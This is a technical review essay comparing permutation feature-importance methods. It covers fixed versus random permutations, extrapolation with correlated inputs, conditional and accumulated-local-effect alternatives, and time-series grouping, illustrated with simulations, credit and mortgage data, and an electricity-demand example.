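The fixed permutations had their largest advantage when the data had few rows, many inputs or noisy outcomes. In some classification scenarios, the baseline's correlation fell below 0.40 while the rank shift's stayed around 0.90.

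Dorador also reports the largest gap between any input's score and its reference score. The methods differ less by this measure. In the regressions with a linear outcome, the gap averaged 0.082 for the rank shift, 0.093 for the index shift and 0.091 for ten random repeats. With a nonlinear outcome, it averaged 0.154, 0.176 and 0.168. Ten random repeats were slightly more accurate than the index shift in both cases.

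### Two changes at once

The baseline uses random permutations and measures the rise in loss, while Dorador's method uses a fixed permutation and measures the change in predictions. Comparing them can't show which difference improved the results. The missing control is a single random permutation scored by the change in predictions.

The simulated rows are independent and in no particular order, so the index shift, which takes the value from half a dataset away, is as arbitrary as taking it from a randomly chosen row. In the regressions with a linear outcome, the correlation rises from 0.900 with one repeat of the baseline to 0.941 with the index shift and 0.953 with the rank shift. The index shift thus accounts for 77% of the total improvement in these regressions, and for 78% to 88% in the other three groups of scenarios. These figures may understate the effect of the score, because an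 ordinary random shuffle is somewhat less noisy than the index shift when the number of rows is even.

The baseline's results with ten repeats support the same conclusion. Ten repeats reduce the variance from the choice of permutation by a factor of ten, but they raised the baseline's correlation by only 0.010 to 0.016. If permutation noise were the main problem, the correlation would have risen much more.

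Part of the remaining problem is noise in the outcomes. Under squared error, this noise enters every loss-increase score, as the algebra in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) also shows, and averaging over more permutations can't remove it. Scores based on the change in predictions don't include this noise.

The choice of reference scores also matters. When a regression has 100 inputs and about as many rows, it gives substantial coefficients to inputs that have no effect on the outcome. Both the reference scores and prediction-change scores count these coefficients. If the inputs are independent, however, the expected loss-increase score of such an input is zero on new rows. The baseline then has a low correlation with the reference even if it measures each input's usefulness perfectly. Dorador's reference suits the question of what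 a fitted model relies on, and the result is a good argument for using prediction-change scores to answer that question. It does not show that fixed permutations are better than random ones.

The choice between squared and absolute changes also had a large effect. Dorador repeated the simulations with each method's default settings, so the new method used absolute instead of squared prediction changes. In the regressions with a linear outcome, the rank shift's correlation rose from 0.953 to 0.996 and the index shift's from 0.941 to 0.992. These increases are several times as large as the difference between the two shifts' correlations.

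The paper doesn't give the formula that turns coefficients into reference scores, but this pattern would be expected if the scores were proportional to the coefficients' absolute values. With identically distributed inputs, absolute prediction changes are proportional to those values, while squared changes are proportional to the squared coefficients. For a model with coefficients 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and five zeros, the correlation between the coefficients and their squares is 0.96. If so, even a squared score measured without error would have reached a correlation of only about 0.96 with the reference scores, slightly above the rank shift's 0.953.

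### Mortgage and credit data

Dorador also tested the methods on two real datasets with mixed input types. One has 2,380 mortgage applications from Boston, with five numeric and seven binary inputs, and the task is to predict an applicant's debt-to-income ratio. The other has 1,000 German loan applicants, with seven numeric and 13 categorical inputs, and the task is to predict whether an applicant is a high credit risk. "Sparse" models in the table have a penalty that removes weak inputs. Each cell gives the correlation with the reference scores, followed by the largest gap in brackets.

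| Data and model | One repeat | Ten repeats | Index shift | Rank shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, sparse | 0.943 (0.472) | 0.944 (0.471) | 0.944 (0.473) | 0.944 (0.473) |
| Mortgage, unpenalized | 0.999 (0.074) | 0.999 (0.073) | 1.000 (0.076) | 1.000 (0.075) |
| Credit, sparse | 0.999 (0.035) | 0.998 (0.044) | 0.997 (0.069) | 0.996 (0.072) |
| Credit, unpenalized | 0.806 (0.196) | 0.773 (0.196) | 0.900 (0.200) | 0.875 (0.255) |

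The methods were practically tied on the mortgage data. On the credit data with a sparse model, the baseline was more accurate, and its largest gap with one repeat was about half the rank shift's. With the unpenalized credit model, both fixed permutations had higher correlations than the baseline, but the rank shift had the largest gap of the four methods.

The unpenalized credit model is also the clearest case where the index shift did better than the rank shift. This fits the calculated bias, since the rank shift inflates evenly split categories more than rare ones and normalization can't remove unequal inflation. One dataset is weak evidence, though, and Dorador doesn't report how far off each input's score was.

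Absolute changes helped a lot in the simulations but did not always help here. With the unpenalized mortgage model, they raised the rank shift's largest gap from 0.075 to 0.185, while the baseline's largest gap stayed at 0.074 with one repeat. An analyst can't assume the default form will agree best with a model's coefficients on real data.

Dorador also fitted random forests to both datasets and compared each method's scores with the forest software's built-in importance scores. The correlations were around 0.98 for the mortgage data but only 0.54 to 0.57 for the credit data, and they differed little between methods. Dorador acknowledges that the built-in scores are a debatable reference, so we can't tell from the low correlations which scores were wrong.

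### How much time a fixed permutation saves

A fixed permutation requires as many predictions as a single random repeat, and slightly more than a tenth as many as ten repeats. The table shows mean times in milliseconds, which also include sorting and the software's other work.

| Scenarios | One repeat | Ten repeats | Index shift | Rank shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, linear outcome | 17.1 | 98.4 | 19.4 | 24.9 |
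| Regression, nonlinear outcome | 17.0 | 98.2 | 19.7 | 25.3 |
| Classification, linear outcome | 26.2 | 189.1 | 21.2 | 27.1 |
| Classification, nonlinear outcome | 26.0 | 185.1 | 20.9 | 27.0 |

By these averages, the rank shift is about four times as fast as ten repeats in regression and seven times as fast in classification. It is slower than one repeat in regression and about as fast in classification. Dorador describes the method as typically at least an order of magnitude faster than ten repeats. The averages don't support that, though it may be true in many of the scenarios with small datasets, which have little influence on the average time.

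The speed ratios were larger on the real datasets. On the mortgage data, the rank shift took 1.63 milliseconds for the sparse model, compared with 5.06 for one repeat and 33.84 for ten. For the unpenalized model, the times were 0.48, 5.84 and 42.06 milliseconds, so the rank shift was 12 times as fast as one repeat and 88 times as fast as ten. On the credit data, it was between six and seven times as fast as one repeat and 43 to 46 times as fast as ten.

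The rank shift and one random repeat require the same number of predictions, so these ratios must come from differences in the software. Dorador likewise attributes the speedups on small datasets to overhead in scikit-learn. This overhead hardly matters when the model is slow or a vendor charges for every prediction. In those cases, the rank shift and a single random permutation each save up to nine-tenths of the time or money that ten repeats would take.

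### Fixing the random seed

Dorador's other argument for a fixed permutation is reproducibility. Two people who run a random method on the same model and data can get different scores, which is awkward in an audit. Fixing the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates random permutations, also prevents this, because the same software with the same seed produces the same permutations every time. Dorador fixes the seed for systemic importance, a companion measure whose software doesn't let users change it.

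A fixed seed makes a score repeatable but not more accurate. If the first run overstates temperature's score by 10%, every later run with that seed will do the same. Two analysts who get identical results have therefore confirmed only that they followed the same procedure. The same is true of the index shift, whose arbitrary pairing comes from the order of the rows instead of a seed. The rank shift reduces the noise from pairing, but it can introduce a bias that also repeats in every run.

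A company with an interest in the result could try a hundred seeds and report the one that gives a sensitive input its lowest score. The rank shift leaves less room for this, although the company could still choose the coding of categories or the order of tied rows. An auditor can prevent a search over seeds by choosing the seed after the company submits its model and data. The auditor can also run several seeds and report how much the scores vary, which gives an estimate of the permutation noise that a single fixed permutation can't provide.

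Different programs may also turn the same seed into different permutations, whereas the rule for a rank shift fits into one sentence, which makes results easier to check independently. This matters for Dorador's own software because PyPI offers the *trust-free* package only in compiled form, under a proprietary license. An auditor who can query the model can reproduce the direct scores from the published definition without the package, as long as the report also specifies the rows, the form of the score, the order of the categories and the treatment of ties.

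## What do the scores mean when inputs are correlated?

Shuffling one of two correlated inputs creates rows that never occur in practice, such as a day that is hot at the airport and cool downtown. The model still returns forecasts for these rows, and the importance score depends on them. This matters little for a plain linear regression, but for more flexible models the score can reflect behavior that users of the forecasts will never see. Conditional methods avoid such rows but give low scores to inputs that the model uses heavily. A method from December 2025, which makes only small changes to each input, avoids both problems in its authors' published tests.

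### Rows that never occur

Extrapolation means asking a model for predictions at input combinations unlike any in its training data. Take two normally distributed inputs with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, and they differ by more than three times that amount in only 0.3% of rows. Shuffling one column raises that share to about 34%. Shuffling can also create impossible rows. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model with inputs for gender and pregnancy, which would have to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

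Dorador's rank shift makes the problem worse. The utility's two thermometers nearly agree, and temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. A random shuffle gives about two-thirds of days an airport reading within 6.7 degrees of their own. The rank shift gives no day such a reading, because values half the sample apart in a normal distribution differ by at least 6.7 degrees. The two thermometers disagree badly in every altered row. Dorador's simulations used mild correlations and simple regressions, so they were unlikely to reveal any harm from this.

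### Ten inputs with known coefficients

Hooker and Mentch measured the effect of extrapolation on simulated data with a known answer. The outcome was

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and every input was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. All inputs were independent except x₁ and x₂, which came from a Gaussian copula. This means drawing two correlated normal variables, here with a correlation of 0.9, and converting each to its position in the sorted order, so that both become uniform but still rise and fall together. Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 rows, fitted a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance. They did this 50 times and averaged the ranks.

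When x₁ and x₂ were independent, all three models ranked the inputs in the order of their coefficients. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the linear regressions still did. But the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, whose coefficient is larger.

In a second experiment, x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8, so their correct average position was fourth from the bottom. With few rows, even small correlations pushed them above x₃, x₄ and x₅. Larger samples eliminated this error when the correlation was small. When it was large, more data moved the pair closer to its correct position, but never below fifth from the bottom, even with 5,000 rows.

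A linear regression has the same slope everywhere, so moving x₁ by 0.5 changes the forecast by the same amount in realistic and unrealistic rows. Correlation can still make the coefficients hard to estimate, but here the standard error for x₁ is only about 0.02.

Hooker and Mentch simulated a simpler case to see what happens in a forest. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has no effect. Suppose a row has a value of 0.9 for both inputs, and the shuffle changes x₂ to 0.1. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same leaf, which is a rectangle in the space of inputs. No training rows are near (0.9, 0.1), so the leaf containing that point must extend to rows farther away. In some trees those rows are near (0.9, 0.9), and the tree predicts about 0.9, which is correct. In others they are near (0.1, 0.1), and the tree predicts about 0.1. The forest averages these predictions,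 so its forecast falls although only an irrelevant input has changed.

When both inputs matter, as in the main experiment, trees also split on them more often because of their combined signal. Neural networks fail in a different way. When a hundred networks were trained on the simpler data, their forecasts differed from one another much more away from that data than near it. These erratic forecasts raise the score whether they are too high or too low.

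The journal version, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, appeared in October 2021 with Siyu Zhou as a third author. It repeats the claim that permutation can vastly overemphasize correlated inputs and argues that measuring importance properly requires fitting at least one more model.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with different software. The forests again gave the correlated pair inflated scores, but this time the neural networks did not. The networks had a mean squared error of about 0.01, which equals the variance of the noise, so they had practically recovered the linear function. The forests' error was 0.12. How badly a model extrapolates therefore depends on both its class and how well it has learned the relationship.

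### Is it wrong to ignore the correlation?

Defenders of permutation importance can reply that it describes the fitted model, and that the model's prediction function responds to the airport reading in the same way however the weather behaves. Breaking the correlation is also the only way to distinguish forecaster A, which uses the airport reading, from forecaster C, which uses the downtown reading.

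In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) accept this much but reject permutation as a way of measuring it. They want an input's score in a linear model to depend only on its own coefficient and spread. One of their reasons is that the correlation may not last, for example if someone later controls the two inputs separately.

The reply answers the objection that permutation measures the wrong quantity, but it leaves another objection standing. Suppose forecaster D makes the same forecast as forecaster A, plus

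2 × (airport temperature − downtown temperature)²

If the gap between the thermometers has a standard deviation of half a degree, the extra term adds about half a megawatt on an average day, so A and D make nearly the same forecasts. Shuffling the downtown column raises that standard deviation to 7 degrees and gives the downtown reading a score of 30,000 in D. That score is higher than the airport's 20,000 in A, although the downtown reading has almost no effect on D's forecasts in normal use.

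The score of 30,000 accurately describes D's function. If the downtown thermometer breaks and shows 10 degrees on a 35-degree day, D's forecast will be 1,250 megawatts too high, while A's will not change. An engineer planning for faulty sensors should therefore include such rows, but they would mislead an auditor who wants to know what drives the forecasts on ordinary days. The training data also contain almost no information about how the model should behave in these rows, so another training run might produce a quite different term.

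Borgonovo and colleagues found a real case in a well-known dataset of Boston house prices. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs, and it explained 92% of the variance in the test data. The share of land zoned for large lots had the highest loss-increase score, about 220. The prices, in thousands of dollars, have a variance of only 84, and if the inputs were independent, an accurate model could not have a score above twice that. Computing Shapley values also requires artificial rows, and when Borgonovo and colleagues computed them for the same regression, one forecast was about −$1,000,000 for a house worth $8,800.

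The random forest was much less affected in this dataset. Its forecasts are averages of training outcomes, so they stay within the range of those outcomes, whereas products of inputs in a regression can grow without limit. A regression is therefore safe from extrapolation only if it has no such products.

An analyst can look for extreme extrapolation by comparing the distributions of forecasts before and after the shuffle. This comparison requires only predictions. In the Boston regression, the forecasts made after the shuffle had a long tail that the original ones lacked. The check would miss the forests' errors in the ten-input experiment, because the erroneous forecasts stayed within the normal range.

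### Replacing values with plausible ones

Conditional permutation replaces an input's values with ones that are plausible given the row's other inputs. For a day that was hot downtown, for example, it replaces the airport reading with one from the range that occurs on such days.

For a linear model with a coefficient of 1 and inputs with a variance of 1, an ordinary shuffle produces an average squared prediction change of 2. If the input has a correlation of 0.9 with another one, and the value of the other is known, only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the variance remains. Two independent draws from what remains differ by 2 × 0.19 = 0.38 on average, after squaring. The general formula, which Zhu and Apley also derive, is

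2β²(1 − ρ²)

where β is the coefficient and ρ the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, the score is only 0.04.

The next table shows the results of both methods for the four forecasters. The two thermometers have a correlation of 0.995 when the gap is half a degree.

| Forecaster | Airport, ordinary | Downtown, ordinary | Airport, conditional | Downtown, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
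| B | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 200 |
| D | 50,000 | 30,000 | 201 | 1 |

Conditional permutation gives A and D nearly the same scores, which is correct if the question is about ordinary use. But the airport's score in A is now far below the weekend's 2,612, even though a 10-degree rise in temperature moves the forecast by 200 megawatts and a weekend moves it by only 80. An analyst who saw only the conditional scores might conclude that this forecaster hardly uses temperature.

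Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect. Like LOCO, a conditional score measures only what an input adds beyond the other inputs. For pairs of correlated inputs, they also recommend a joint score, which an analyst can't calculate from the two separate scores.

The two teams that ran the ten-input experiment disagreed about the correct answer. Hooker and Mentch judged the models by the coefficients, so x₁ should tie with x₃. Borgonovo and colleagues used the conditional score as the ground truth. That score for x₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises to 0.9, which puts x₁ below x₇, an input with half its coefficient. The linear regression's ordinary permutation ranking is correct only by the coefficient standard, and the forest's ranking is wrong by both standards.

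Retraining the model after shuffling an input can change how important that input looks. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature looked important under the usual out-of-bag permutation, but quite unimportant when they shuffled its column and retrained the forest. They warn that someone who kept only the inputs with the highest permutation scores might have chosen temperature instead of the year.

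Conditional permutation also requires a model of how the inputs depend on one another. An early version for random forests, by Carolin Strobl and colleagues, divides the rows into bins with similar values of the correlated inputs and shuffles only within each bin. If many inputs are correlated, the bins must be wide to contain enough rows, so shuffling within them still causes some extrapolation.

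Another problem is that conditional Shapley values can give a nonzero score to an input the model doesn't use. Zhu and Apley calculate an example in which the model uses only one of two inputs. With a correlation of 0.9 and the coefficient and variances set to 1, the used input scores 0.39 and the unused one 0.20. Conditional permutation always gives the unused input a score of zero, because changing it can't change the forecast.

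### What a forest's score converges to

Correlation between inputs makes a random forest's importance scores harder to interpret, even with unlimited data. *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) works out what the scores converge to as the number of rows grows. It assumes that every combination of inputs can occur and that the forest learns the true regression function, so the forest has no extrapolation problem in the limit.

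The reason is visible if all inputs except j are held fixed. The original value of j comes from its conditional distribution given the others, and the shuffled value comes from its overall distribution. The two are independent, so the mean squared difference between the two forecasts is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference of their means. Averaging over the other inputs gives

limit = total Sobol' effect + marginal total Sobol' effect + mean shift

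The marginal version is the total Sobol' effect calculated as if input j were independent of the others. The mean shift measures how far the shuffle moves the average forecast at given values of the other inputs.

In the linear example with a correlation of 0.9, the three terms are 0.19, 1 and 0.81, which add up to 2. With independent inputs they would be 1, 1 and 0. The total is the same because the model is additive, and Bénard and colleagues show that the limit is twice the marginal effect in every additive model. In these models, the score clearly measures what the model itself relies on.

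The standard recipe based on single trees converges to this limit, as does scikit-learn's version, which uses test data. A version in the R package randomForestSRC averages the shuffled predictions over the trees before computing the error, which removes the marginal term. In the linear example, this version's limit is 0.19 + 0.81 = 1. Correlated inputs can therefore rank differently in different packages.

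The limit is harder to defend when correlated inputs also interact. Bénard and colleagues give an example with five normally distributed inputs. If x₃ is positive, the outcome is 1.5x₁x₂ plus noise; otherwise it is x₄x₅ plus noise. The correlation is 0.9 between x₁ and x₂ and 0.6 between x₄ and x₅. As shares of the outcome's variance, the terms for x₁ are 0.07 for the total Sobol' index, 0.35 for the marginal index and 0.86 for the mean shift. Half their sum is 0.64, so x₁ ranks above x₃, which scores 0.47 on the same scale. The total Sobol' index puts x₁ and x₂ in a tie for last place, and the marginal index would put x₃ first. x₁ therefore ranks above x₃ only because of the mean shift, a term for which Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation.

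Forests trained on 3,000 rows from this example gave x₁ an average score of only 0.24. The true function has large negative values when x₁ and x₂ are far from zero and have opposite signs, but the training data contained almost no such rows, so the forests could not learn this. Extrapolation therefore lowered the score here but raised the scores in the ten-input experiment, so an analyst can't correct for it by assuming that correlated inputs always score too high.

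Bénard and colleagues propose a replacement importance score for random forests, the Sobol-MDA. To score input j, the method sends each row down both branches of every split on j that it reaches, so the row ends up in several leaves. The new prediction is the average outcome of the training rows that reach the same set of leaves. The score is the resulting increase in out-of-bag error divided by the outcome's variance, and computing it requires no retraining.

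One test used 1,000 rows and 200 inputs in five groups of 40. Inputs within a group had correlations of 0.8, and only one input per group mattered. The Sobol-MDA ranked those five inputs at the top in 90% of runs, the randomForestSRC version did so in 33%, and the standard recipe never did. A method that retrained the forest, leaving out one input at a time, also failed in every run, because splitting the data made its scores too noisy.

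Bénard and colleagues prove that the Sobol-MDA converges to the total Sobol' index even when inputs are correlated and interact. But the proof requires each tree to have fewer leaves than the base-2 logarithm of its number of rows. That limit is about 20 leaves for a million rows, and trees in practice usually have far more. The method also needs the trees and the training data, so an outsider can't use it on a black-box forecaster.

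### Restricted permutations

Borgonovo and colleagues, who include Cynthia Rudin, one of the inventors of model reliance, propose a conditional method that works for any model. It builds on an idea from Fisher and colleagues: predict input j from the other inputs, shuffle the prediction errors among the rows, and add them back to the predictions. This can still produce impossible values. If both inputs run from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.95, a row with a predicted value of 0.98 may receive an error that takes it above 1. The new version avoids this with a transformation:

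1. Convert each input to a normal distribution by replacing every value with the normal value at the same position in the sorted order.
2. Predict the transformed input j from the other transformed inputs, and keep the errors.
3. Shuffle the errors, add them back to the predictions, and convert the results to the original scale.

If a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the inputs, the altered rows follow the same distribution as the original ones. For an accurate model, an input's score is then twice its total Sobol' effect. Borgonovo and colleagues prove a similar result for a variant that uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the inputs that preserve their correlations.

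In the ten-input experiment, built with a Gaussian copula, both variants came close to the conditional ground truth for linear regressions and neural networks, but the results for forests varied more. In a harder test on the Boston data, the score for the share of land zoned for large lots fell from 220 to 0.72 with shuffled errors but only to 54 with knockoffs. The two variants should agree if the assumption holds and the estimates are good, so at least one of these conditions must fail here, and an analyst would not know which number to report.

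The difference between the ordinary and restricted scores also can't measure the extrapolation error. Restricting the permutation lowers a correlated input's score even if the model extrapolates perfectly, as the fall from 2 to 0.38 shows. Borgonovo and colleagues nevertheless describe a neural network's scores for highway access and property tax as inflated, because the ordinary score for highway access was about 300% higher than the restricted one.

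Other conditional methods come with a guarantee about false positives. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* also shuffles prediction errors, but uses them to test whether an input adds anything to the others. If it adds nothing, a test at the 5% level should identify it as important only about 5% of the time. This is useful for choosing inputs but not for describing forecaster A, because the airport reading determines nearly the whole forecast even though it adds almost nothing to the downtown reading.

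### Accumulated local effects

The method of Zhu and Apley changes each input only slightly, so the altered rows stay close to real ones, and then adds up the small effects. For input j, it works as follows:

1. Divide the range of the input into intervals with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For every row, make two forecasts, one with the input at the lower edge of the row's interval and one with it at the upper edge. Leave the other inputs alone. The difference between the forecasts is the row's local effect.
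3. Average the local effects within each interval, and add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest. This gives a curve that shows how the forecast changes with the input.
4. Take the variance of the curve's height over all rows. This is the input's main-effect score.

Averaging can hide interactions. If an input raises the forecast on half the rows and lowers it by as much on the others, the averaged curve is flat. Zhu and Apley therefore also define a total-effect score. To compute it, they build many separate curves, each linking one individual local effect from every interval, and take the variance over all of them. Their preferred version links rows whose other inputs are similar.

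For a linear model, both scores equal β² times the variance of the input, whatever the correlation. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, they equal 1, while an ordinary shuffle gives 2 and ranks the inputs the same way. With narrow intervals, the main-effect scores for forecaster D are about 10,000 for the airport and close to zero for downtown, the same as for forecaster A. The method thus gives full credit to the input that D uses and none to the term that matters only in unrealistic rows.

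Zhu and Apley compared total-effect and permutation scores on neural networks trained on 200 rows with two almost identical inputs of roughly equal importance. They repeated this 100 times and reported square roots of the scores. The total-effect scores averaged 0.29 and 0.31, with standard deviations of about 0.03. The permutation scores averaged 0.47 and 0.51, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.19. For a perfect model, the permutation scores would have been about 0.41 and 0.43. In the worst case, the permutation scores were 0.20 for one input and 0.93 for the other.

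A second simulation used 10,000 rows and three models that forecast equally well. Inputs x₁ and x₂ interacted and should have tied for first place. Input x₃, which had a correlation of 0.9 with x₂, should have come third.

| Model | Permutation: x₁, x₂, x₃ | Accumulated local effects: x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.31, 2.32, 1.58 | 1.63, 1.63, 1.14 |
| Boosted trees | 2.29, 2.04, 1.77 | 1.65, 1.56, 1.17 |
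| Random forest | 2.29, 1.87, 2.01 | 1.69, 1.65, 1.24 |

Permutation importance ranked x₃ above x₂ in the forest, while the new scores hardly differed between models. Zhu and Apley count this consistency as an advantage. It is an advantage for explaining forecasts on realistic rows, where the three models nearly agree. But the new scores don't show that the models differ on unrealistic rows, which matters if a broken sensor could produce such rows.

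Zhu and Apley's method needs two predictions per row for each input. They report times of at most about 3 seconds per input, compared with 10 seconds to a minute for permutation, but they shuffled each input 50 times for permutation. A single shuffle would need about half as many predictions as their method.

Near-duplicates also require very narrow intervals. The utility's intervals would have to be about half a degree wide to keep the altered rows realistic, and with one summer of data each would contain only about two days. Wider intervals would bring back some extrapolation, though much less than a shuffle. The tests so far come from the method's inventors, though Borgonovo and colleagues tried two other scores based on local effects in the ten-input experiment. One, which averages squared local effects without adding them up along the input's range, depended on the interval width and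 ranked the inputs poorly. The other, based on squared slopes, gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, which agrees with their coefficients.

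## What changes when the forecaster works on time series?

Permutation importance assumes that any row could have received any other row's value. Time series violate this assumption because each value depends on when it occurred. Analysts can fix much of this problem by permuting all of a variable's past values together, or by moving whole stretches of consecutive values. Dorador's index shift is unsafe on rows in date order because it can pair every day with the same date in another year. If analysts refit the model as new data arrive, the score applies to a sequence of models instead of one.

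### Why the order of the rows matters

Rows are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but successive days usually aren't. Today's temperature, for example, resembles yesterday's. This correlation of a series with its own earlier values is called autocorrelation. Many forecasters use several recent values of a series as separate inputs, called lags. Shuffling one lag while leaving the others in place creates histories that could never have happened.

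Seasons cause a similar problem. Shuffling temperatures over a whole year puts January readings into July rows. If the month is also an input, the model has to extrapolate to forecast demand for a July day with frost.

When a feature has a trend, its score depends on how many years the dataset covers. Suppose steady growth in the number of customers raises the utility's forecast by 10 megawatts each year. Over T years, this contribution is spread evenly over a range of 10T megawatts, so its expected squared prediction change is (10T)²/6. That is 1,667 with ten years of data and 6,667 with twenty. The weekend, which scores 2,612, ranks above the number of customers in the shorter dataset and below it in the longer one, even if the prediction function is the same.

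Economists often remove trends before fitting a model. *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting* (Buckmann and Joseph, 2022) uses three-month changes in industrial production and stock prices instead of their levels. If a value from 1992 is placed in a row from 2015, a change is still plausible, but a stock index level is not. The importance scores then measure how much the model relies on these changes.

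### Permuting all the lags together

Let x(t) be today's value of a series and x(t − 1) yesterday's. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The forecast for tomorrow is

f = 2x(t) − x(t − 1)

The forecast is today's value plus the change since yesterday, or 2x(t) − x(t − 1), so it extends the latest change by one more day. Permuting x(t) alone gives an expected squared prediction change of 2 × 2² = 8, and permuting x(t − 1) alone gives 2 × 1² = 2.

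Now apply the same permutation to both columns, so that each row receives two successive values from another day. The new forecast is the one the model made on that other day, and the expected squared change is twice the variance of the forecasts:

2 × (4 + 1 − 2 × 2 × 0.95) = 2.4

The separate scores add up to 10, more than four times the joint score. Day-to-day changes in the real series have a standard deviation of 0.32. Shuffling one column raises this to 1.41, and the model extends the false jumps into the future. The joint permutation uses only changes that occurred in the real series.

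The separate scores also depend on how the analyst writes the inputs. The analyst could write the same forecaster as today's value plus the change since yesterday. Permuting these inputs separately gives scores of 2 and 0.2 instead of 8 and 2, although every forecast is the same. The joint score is 2.4 either way, so it is the better measure of how much the model relies on the series.

For a time series, the natural group is all the lags of one variable. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) also defines a score that permutes everything outside the group to measure how well the model forecasts from that group alone.

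Groups can also be based on the data. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) clusters inputs by their correlations, shuffles each cluster jointly, and drops the clusters that contribute nothing. This keeps strongly correlated inputs together even if they come from different variables. But if past temperatures and past demand end up in one cluster, they share a single score. Grouping by variable scores them separately, but it can pair a week of hot weather with the demand of a cool week.

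Standard software doesn't always form these groups. The *permutation_importance* function in macroforecast, a Python package for economic forecasting, shuffles one column at a time, with ten repeats by default. An analyst who supplies 12 monthly lags as 12 columns would therefore get a separate score for each lag, the equivalent of the 8 and the 2. The package's documentation recommends a conditional method for highly correlated predictors.

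Grouping also greatly reduces computation. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) describes a model for data from TransnetBW, a German grid operator. Each forecast uses 168 past values of seven series and 168 future values of six, for a total of 2,184. Explaining a single forecast with a common sampling method for Shapley values takes 4,368,000 model calls. If the analyst instead treats each of the 13 stretches of 168 values as a group and permutes each group once, scoring the model on 1,000 forecasts takes 14,000 calls. However, the group scores don't identify which hours mattered or explain any single forecast.

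Significance tests for groups may still be invalid for time series. In *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, Chamma, Thirion and Engemann developed a conditional permutation test that controls false positives even when groups are highly correlated with one another. Their proof assumes that the test rows are independent draws from the same distribution, and grouping the lags within each row doesn't make successive rows independent.

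### Moving blocks of time

Some forecasters take the whole series as input and build their own lags, or carry memory from one day to the next. The analyst then has no lag columns to permute and must alter the series itself. Shuffling single days would make every pair of successive values unrelated. In the two-lag example, forecasts from the shuffled series would have a variance of 5 instead of 1.2, and the expected squared prediction change would be 5 + 1.2 = 6.2.

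Moving blocks of successive days preserves most of the pairs. If each block has b days, only the first day of a block has a predecessor from an unrelated period. That day has an expected squared change of 6.2, and the others have 2.4, so the average is

2.4 + 3.8/b

This is 2.9 with blocks of a week and 2.5 with blocks of 30 days. A model with more lags needs longer blocks, because more days have a history that crosses a boundary. But long blocks leave few ways to rearrange the data. A summer of 92 days has only three blocks of 30 days, which can appear in six orders, one of which is the original order.

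Blocks can also show which part of the past a model uses. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) considers datasets with many series of equal length, such as the hourly temperatures of many days. To score the afternoon readings, the method replaces them with readings from the same hours of another day, keeps the morning readings unchanged, and averages the effect over all the replacement days. Because the hours match, cold night readings never replace warm afternoon ones, although the temperature can still jump where readings from the two days meet.

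An analyst with ten years of data can also preserve the normal seasonal pattern by exchanging the temperatures of one July with those of another. The score then measures how much the model relies on departures from that pattern.

*TsSHAP* (2023) keeps even more of the original series. To test whether its explanations are robust, it uses a moving average to separate a slow-moving trend from the remaining fluctuations, resamples the fluctuations in blocks, and adds them back to the trend. This produces realistic variations on a series, but it would measure a model's total reliance on that series poorly, because a forecaster that uses only the trend would score close to zero.

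### The index shift on rows in date order

In two years of daily data, shifting the index by half the dataset, or 365 days, gives each day the value from the same date in the other year.

Suppose temperature follows a smooth seasonal curve that rises 10 degrees above its mean in summer and falls 10 degrees below it in winter. Weather adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The curve has a variance of 50 and the weather a variance of 9. If a forecaster adds 1 megawatt per degree, the expected squared change in its prediction under a random permutation is 2 × (50 + 9) = 118. The result of the index shift depends heavily on the number of years.

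| Length of data | Where each day's new value comes from | Random permutation | Index shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Half a year away | 118 | 218 |
| 2 years | Same date, other year | 118 | 18 |
| 3 years | A year and a half away | 118 | 218 |
| 4 years | Same date, two years away | 118 | 18 |

If the data cover an even number of years, the seasonal curve cancels out and only the weather contributes to the score. If they cover an odd number, the shift swaps summer with winter and doubles the seasonal contribution. With two years of data, an input determined only by the date, such as the month, therefore scores almost exactly zero even if the forecaster relies heavily on it.

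The result for two years would be a reasonable answer if the question were how much the model relies on departures from the seasonal pattern. But an analyst who added a third year of data would unknowingly change what the score measures, and temperature's score would become 12 times as large.

Even two missing rows can change a variable's score. With 730 rows, the shift moves each day's weekend flag by 52 weeks and one day, and the flag scores 30% lower than under a random permutation. With 728 rows, the shift is exactly 52 weeks, so every Saturday receives another Saturday's value and the flag scores zero.

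Fisher and colleagues' split-half estimate has the same weakness. Dorador's simulations could not reveal the problem because their rows were independent. The rank shift doesn't depend on the dates, although it has its own limitation.

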